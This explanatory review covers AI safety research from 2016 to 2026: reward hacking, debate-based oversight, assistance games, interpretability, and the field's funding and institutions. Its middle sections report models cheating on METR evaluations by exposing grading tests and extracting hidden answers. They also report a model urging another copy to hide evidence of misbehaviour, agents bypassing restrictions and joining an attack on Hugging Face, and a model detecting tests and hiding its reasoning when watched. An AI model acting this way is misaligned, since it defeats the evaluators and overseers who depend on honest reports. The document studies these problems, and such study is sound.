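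By 2026, reinforcement learning from human feedback was one of several stages of training. Companies also use "verifiable rewards", where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, so no person has to judge it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, describes the two methods as complementary, because no program can check whether advice is tactful or a story is good.

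Preference learning solved part of the original problem, since people can now train a machine towards a goal that they can't write down. But the reward model is "at best a proxy objective", as Lambert puts it, and training a language model too hard against it makes the language model worse. Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. This limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

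### Reward hacking in 2026

Verifiable rewards don't prevent reward hacking either, because a program that checks answers can have loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

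| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust and warned that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. But the measurement changes more than twentyfold depending on how the evaluators treat cheating, which is good evidence that reward hacking has persisted.

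OpenAI's boat-racing agent of 2016 could not recognise that it was being watched, but GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test it was in. In one of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. It added that it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers would then struggle to tell whether a model had stopped misbehaving or was hiding it.

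### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

Reward hacking is especially hard to prevent when a system is more capable than whoever judges it. In 2016, Christiano proposed amplification to address this. The version he and his colleagues published in 2018 combines answers to easier subquestions to produce a training signal for a hard question, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. OpenAI later trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries. This was an easier test than Christiano's relativity textbook example, because a book divides neatly into sections.

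In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a related method called recursive reward modelling. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as using models trained on human preferences to give feedback to other models, so that each generation helps train a more capable one.

Researchers have tested debate more thoroughly. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides which answer is right. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that honesty would be the best strategy even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

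In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but this may only show that debaters are good at finding quotations. The benefit was small or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges the solution. Adding a critic improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five combinations of models they tried, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds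 of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as the authors acknowledge.

Debate can also help people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when people instead questioned a single AI adviser that might be defending either statement.

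The improvement is large, but participants were still right only 58% of the time after the debate, and guessing would have been right half the time. Their first answers were worse than guesses partly because about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

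These experiments tested debate as a way to judge finished models. Christiano and his colleagues wanted to train models with it, which is harder because the models can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve a problem, as "Alice", and to criticise the solution, as "Bob". A weaker model, whose weights stayed fixed, judged whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

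Without Bob, Alice soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed high for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The longer-lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

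But Bob also cheated in early trials, winning nearly every time by writing very long criticisms, which the judge found convincing. The researchers solved this by limiting him to 150 words, though this could prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues thought that without such limits, debate would probably teach models to fool the judge by default. They also described a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

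Making the debaters cooperate doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better when two advisers worked through their disagreement than when they debated, but stronger judges did about 3 points worse. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025, and Elasky and colleagues note that all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. Companies already use AI models to score other models' answers in training, so a method that makes those scores harder to exploit would be valuable now. But no experiment has come close to testing the supervision of systems far beyond human ability, which was the original problem.

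### Assistance games

Russell's group tried to remove the machine's reason to fool its judge by making its reward depend on what the person really wants rather than on what she approves. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Christiano and colleagues described their own method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences. In that sense, every chatbot trained on human feedback uses a simplified version of the idea. But the simplified version leaves out the machine's uncertainty about what the person wants, which was Russell's main reason for expecting a machine to accept correction.

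For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals, because the machine has to consider every goal the person might have and needs a realistic model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a much larger game, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan.

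An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its guesses about the plan were usually wrong at first. The researchers then separated guessing the plan from deciding what to do. Their new assistant predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. It built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions a simulated person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate human helpers built about 3%.

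People rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a wall was too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant would often remove the rest. Russell wanted this kind of response to correction, but an assistant that responds this way may still resist being switched off.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human preferences, because that method was hard to apply to their game. They outlined how to train a language model in an assistance game, with an AI playing the person, but left the training to future work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) identifies an open problem, finding algorithms that provably learn to play these games optimally, and proposes a method for a subclass called communication games.

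Corrigibility, the problem that the off-switch game addressed, also remains unsolved. No known method guarantees that a current model will accept being stopped, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to bypass restrictions.

### Agent foundations without MIRI

MIRI no longer puts most of its effort into the mathematics it championed in 2016, but others have continued it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) is a mathematician's invitation to his colleagues to work on the subject, with MIRI's results as a starting point. Levine returns to FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Critch showed that two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, but nobody knows how long is enough. If the answer is astronomically long, the theorem has no practical use. Levine also refers to a "repaired" version of the argument and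 lists a condition of Critch's theorem that someone still has to establish for a specific formal system.

Work on this kind of cooperation has progressed. Duclaux and colleagues have checked proofs of it by computer. Oesterheld and others study programs that run each other's code instead of searching for proofs. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each sometimes acts without running the other. Advocates of this approach consider it more robust than proof search.

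Researchers also still study reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It lets theorists describe agents that reason about one another without an infinite regress. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) builds on this work and cites *Logical Induction*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar self-referring oracle to study several agents that learn at once.

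Logical induction has theoretical uses but no known practical ones. Levine suggests it could describe how a program gradually becomes more confident that another program will cooperate, before it finds a proof. This could eventually matter, since AI agents have begun to deal with one another and can sometimes read each other's code. But they could also use this ability to collude against the people they work for.

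In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers considered the next 20 years and doubted that agent foundations would be of practical use. Halfway through that period, their doubts look right. Reward hacking persists, which is consistent with Soares's reply that alignment needs a principled understanding of how a system reasons, but this doesn't show that MIRI's mathematics would have provided that understanding.

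### Why interpretability grew

Interpretability, the study of how an AI system represents and processes information internally, was a minor part of safety research in 2016. FLI funded some work on transparency and sponsored a workshop, but interpretability was not among the five main problems in *Concrete Problems* or the eight in MIRI's machine-learning agenda. Interpretability has since become a large programme, and Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, has led work on it at OpenAI and Anthropic.

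One reason is that engineers choose how a neural network learns but don't write the rules it follows. Training produces a huge set of numbers whose meaning nobody specified. This matters much more now than when networks only recognised photographs or played Go, because no set of tests can cover everything a network might do if it can write software, give medical advice and act on its own.

Tests are also less convincing when a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it detects a test, its behaviour in the test won't reveal this, but its internal workings might.

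For now, safety staff rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used this text to reconstruct what the agents had planned. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If developers penalise a model for incriminating thoughts, it may also learn to write harmless-looking text, which is why METR praised OpenAI for not training its model this way.

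Interpretability would be most useful when a model's written reasoning is missing or misleading, but it doesn't yet work dependably in those cases. Levine still treats how to define a learned concept mathematically as an open question. He says activation steering, which tries to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals, is often brittle and unreliable.

### What researchers didn't foresee

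None of the main research agendas of 2016 treated language models as the likely route to general AI. Researchers mostly imagined an agent that began with almost no knowledge and learned by trial and error, like the cleaning robot that had to discover the danger of putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Even the 2017 work on human preferences used only games and simulated robots. Christiano's research adapted better than most, partly because he aimed to align whatever kind of AI turned out to work.

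A language model learns a great deal about people before anyone trains it with rewards. It can explain why the mop is dangerous and what someone probably means by "clean the office". This made it much easier to get a machine to understand ordinary human wishes, which had looked like one of the hardest problems in 2016. But as Open Philanthropy had pointed out in 2015, a machine can understand what people want and still pursue something else. The instructions had ruled out some of the strategies that METR counted as cheating.

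Training by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, has also returned. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only about 5% as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model as on training the underlying language model, but Lambert writes that reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of the computing power used for leading models. So the older picture of an agent pursuing a score its designers chose is more relevant again, though the agent now starts with broad knowledge of the world, including how people check its work.

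Most of the 2016 research on control also assumed one machine and one person, or one group of designers. The off-switch game, for example, has one robot and one human, and doesn't cover what a robot should do when its instructions come from other robots. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took up a goal from another AI agent rather than a human.

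## Who does this work in 2026, and how does it compare?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed count of the field. Charitable funders expected to give well over $1 billion in 2026. Like Farquhar's estimate for 2016, both figures depend heavily on what the person counting included.

### Counting people

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese found about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025, he found about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

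For the 2025 count, he included organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it. He used staff pages, LinkedIn and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on the subject. The count leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as people who do relevant research but don't call it AGI safety.

Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of Russell's centre at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical researchers, not 10. McAleese counted 5 people at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge in 2022 and 25 in 2025, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. So part of the growth from 400 to 1,100 comes from a looser rule for whom to count.

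The total is even harder to compare with 2016. McAleese's chart shows about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but it assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. One reader who was around at the time guessed that there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the chart's figure was too high. The same assumption probably makes his estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff too low.

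Comparing only the safety researchers at a few AI companies is safer. By Farquhar's figures, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had roughly four to seven at the end of 2016. McAleese estimated that in 2025 Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Both men were outside the companies and were estimating the number of full-time technical researchers. Their estimates imply a more than tenfold increase.

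### Counting money

The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would be about 90 times the 2016 figure. Both figures count grants when the funder approves them, and the older one covers slightly more kinds of work.

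One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate. That grant is about 24 times what the whole field spent in 2016.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* independently puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year. These totals aren't comparable to Farquhar's $6.56 million, because he counted money when it was spent and included salaries at AI companies.

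The field has more large funders than in 2016, but Coefficient still accounts for more than half of the expected total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 relied on two familiar donors, Jaan Tallinn ($34.1 million) and Dustin Moskovitz ($29 million). The biggest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June.

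Much of this money depends on the success of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a large part of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance of such a fall was probably higher than 10%. Another thought the fall might not matter much, because money for safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

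Wealth from AI also gives donors a financial interest in the companies they may want governments to restrain. Coefficient tries to avoid this by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work in Asia and Europe, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

### Company teams and outside evaluators

Company safety teams now work on the systems their employers sell. They train models to behave well and check them for dangerous abilities before release. Anthropic's team is especially strong in interpretability, and Google DeepMind's team has tested debate as a training method.

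Outside evaluators are newer. METR (about 31 people in 2025) and Apollo Research (about 19) test how dangerous companies' models are. Redwood Research develops "AI control" methods, meant to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. In 2016 no independent group had this kind of access to a company's most advanced systems.

Such access let outsiders judge the attack on Hugging Face without relying entirely on OpenAI's account. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate.

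Evaluators can't stop a release. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A METR report on Anthropic, which 80,000 Hours (2026) discussed in November, was published only in redacted form.

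The evaluators' funding isn't fully separate from the industry either. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public. Anthropic did so in November, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. Someone investigating OpenAI could therefore benefit indirectly if its shares do well.

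The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which AI companies examine one another's security before deployment.

### Governments

In 2016 no government had an institute for testing advanced AI. Britain and the United States both set one up in 2023.

McAleese counted about 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 of them in technical roles. The institute tests models and runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with two other agencies on AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study interpretability, control and reliability. AI Forge's latest awards are worth about $1.5 million each for one year.

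The Super Intelligence Force, a new American body, held its first meeting in October 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and asked an official to set up a system for reporting incidents. Its head is Jay Clayton, whom thezvi called "an excellent pick" in *AI #189*. The government's first assignment to the group included loss of control, which officials had treated as a distant question in 2016.

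Some states have acted sooner than Congress. California requires the largest AI companies to report publicly how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Rodriguez, 2026, *It's still up to us in 2027*). This lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but a company can publish a weak plan and still comply.

MIRI now has no trouble getting people to listen. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi quotes Soares describing a meeting he had arranged with one member of Congress. About six members came by, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?"

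Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will probably put AI regulation near the top of their agenda, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The election is weaker evidence that the public worries about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that voters backed new restrictions on data centres or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete results, but campaigns against data centres had mostly been about noise, electricity bills and the environment. Blocking data centres in one state may also just move construction to another.

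### Policy institutes and campaigners

Policy research, which relied heavily on volunteers in 2016, now has permanent institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI had about 40 people in McAleese's count. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, founded in 2019, had about 20.

Campaign groups go beyond policy research. Encode and the Secure AI Project press for strong state laws, while the Midas Project and Nightingale tell the public what AI companies are doing. PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023, had about 30 people between them in 2025. Other campaigners work alone. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Elliot Callender, who demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month and was planning protests at the US Capitol.

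Supporters of regulation also spend money on elections through political action committees. Tomorrow Together backs candidates who favour rules for AI and data centres, and its candidates won all six races it spent money on in November. Leading the Future, a committee on the other side, started with more than $100 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and several investors, but reported no new donations in the third quarter.

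By 2026 some AI researchers were leaving their jobs to campaign or warn the public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and told *WIRED* that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Robert O'Callahan left a Google team designing faster AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too quickly. These resignations don't indicate how many of their colleagues agree.

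### Training newcomers

In 2016 MIRI's summer programme had 14 participants. By 2026 several organisations ran research fellowships, in which newcomers work on a project with an experienced mentor. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* compares the projects of four: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. MATS says 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Some of them would probably have done so without the fellowship.

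BlueDot Impact started in 2022 with training courses and now also gives grants to people entering the field. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,200. Its staff had grown from 6 to 20 in six months, and it planned to reach about 50 within a year.

Coefficient says the field now has more promising projects than people to work on them, whereas in 2016 MIRI was short of money. Yet newcomers struggle to find jobs. Garg had applied for AI safety research posts for months, mostly without success. Rodriguez's explanation is that employers want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work. Fellowships can teach both, but they usually pay less than companies. Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that he had turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for a Pivotal fellowship at a third of the salary.

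### China and other countries

China is producing more safety research but has few independent organisations. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a group that tracks this research, counted about 36 papers on the safety of advanced AI in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, though two months are weak evidence of a trend.

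The state leads most of this work in China. The Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute that also builds language models, produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database. The lab's director chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at universities and other institutes.

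ChinaTalk blames the shortage of independent groups more on funding than on a lack of concern. Chinese charities must work under the Communist Party's leadership, and a 2016 law made foreign funding much harder to receive. China has very few jobs like those at small non-profits in San Francisco or London, where a young researcher can spend years on an idea that no government yet considers important. State institutes may be better placed to turn research into binding standards, but they are less likely to support research on unpopular questions.

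Money and organisations have also spread elsewhere. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a Berlin-based fund. Astralis supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub, among others. McAleese counted about 50 people at the European Union's AI Office, more than at any other organisation on his non-technical list.

### Growth compared with what?

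The AI industry has also grown over the same period. Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft totalled $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, Understanding AI reports. At that rate, the companies spend as much in about 18 hours as Manifund's 13 funders expected to give in the year. The comparison is crude, because data centres have many uses and the funders' total leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams.

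Growth rates are more informative. The number of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose about 170%, from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026). McAleese's count of technical safety researchers roughly doubled over the same period, even with a looser counting rule. Safety researchers therefore probably became a smaller share of AI researchers.

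Whether safety funding is growing faster than AI investment depends on the measure. The expected giving of Manifund's funders in 2026 is a little over three times their 2025 total, a faster increase than in the five companies' capital spending. But The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that investment in AI infrastructure and models would rise more than fivefold, from $145 billion to $769 billion, assuming that the second half of the year matched the first.

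Growth in AI creates more safety work. Each new model needs testing, and methods that worked on an older one may fail, as they did when Astra detected that it was being tested. Even twice as many researchers can fall behind if models become more capable faster than researchers can learn to check them.

AI companies can also use the language of safety to raise money for building more capable systems. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says it aims to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting that money as safety funding would make the safety field look several times richer without showing that anyone had done more safety research.

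### 2016 and 2026

The sizes in the first row follow different rules, so they show only the rough scale of the change.

| | Around 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few dozen full-time jobs, $6.6 million spent | About 1,100 full-time jobs (2025 count), about $1.85 billion in expected grants |
| Funders | Mainly Musk, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn | Coefficient Giving for over half of expected grants, a dozen other large or mid-sized funders, governments and AI companies |
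| Employers | Small institutes, universities and a few company researchers | AI companies, research non-profits, outside evaluators, government institutes, universities and campaign groups |
| Main methods | Mathematics, simple models, small experiments and philosophical argument | Tests of advanced language models, interpretability, AI control, policy research and campaigning |
| Relation to governments | Answered requests for evidence | Governments test models and fund research, and campaigners draft laws and support candidates |
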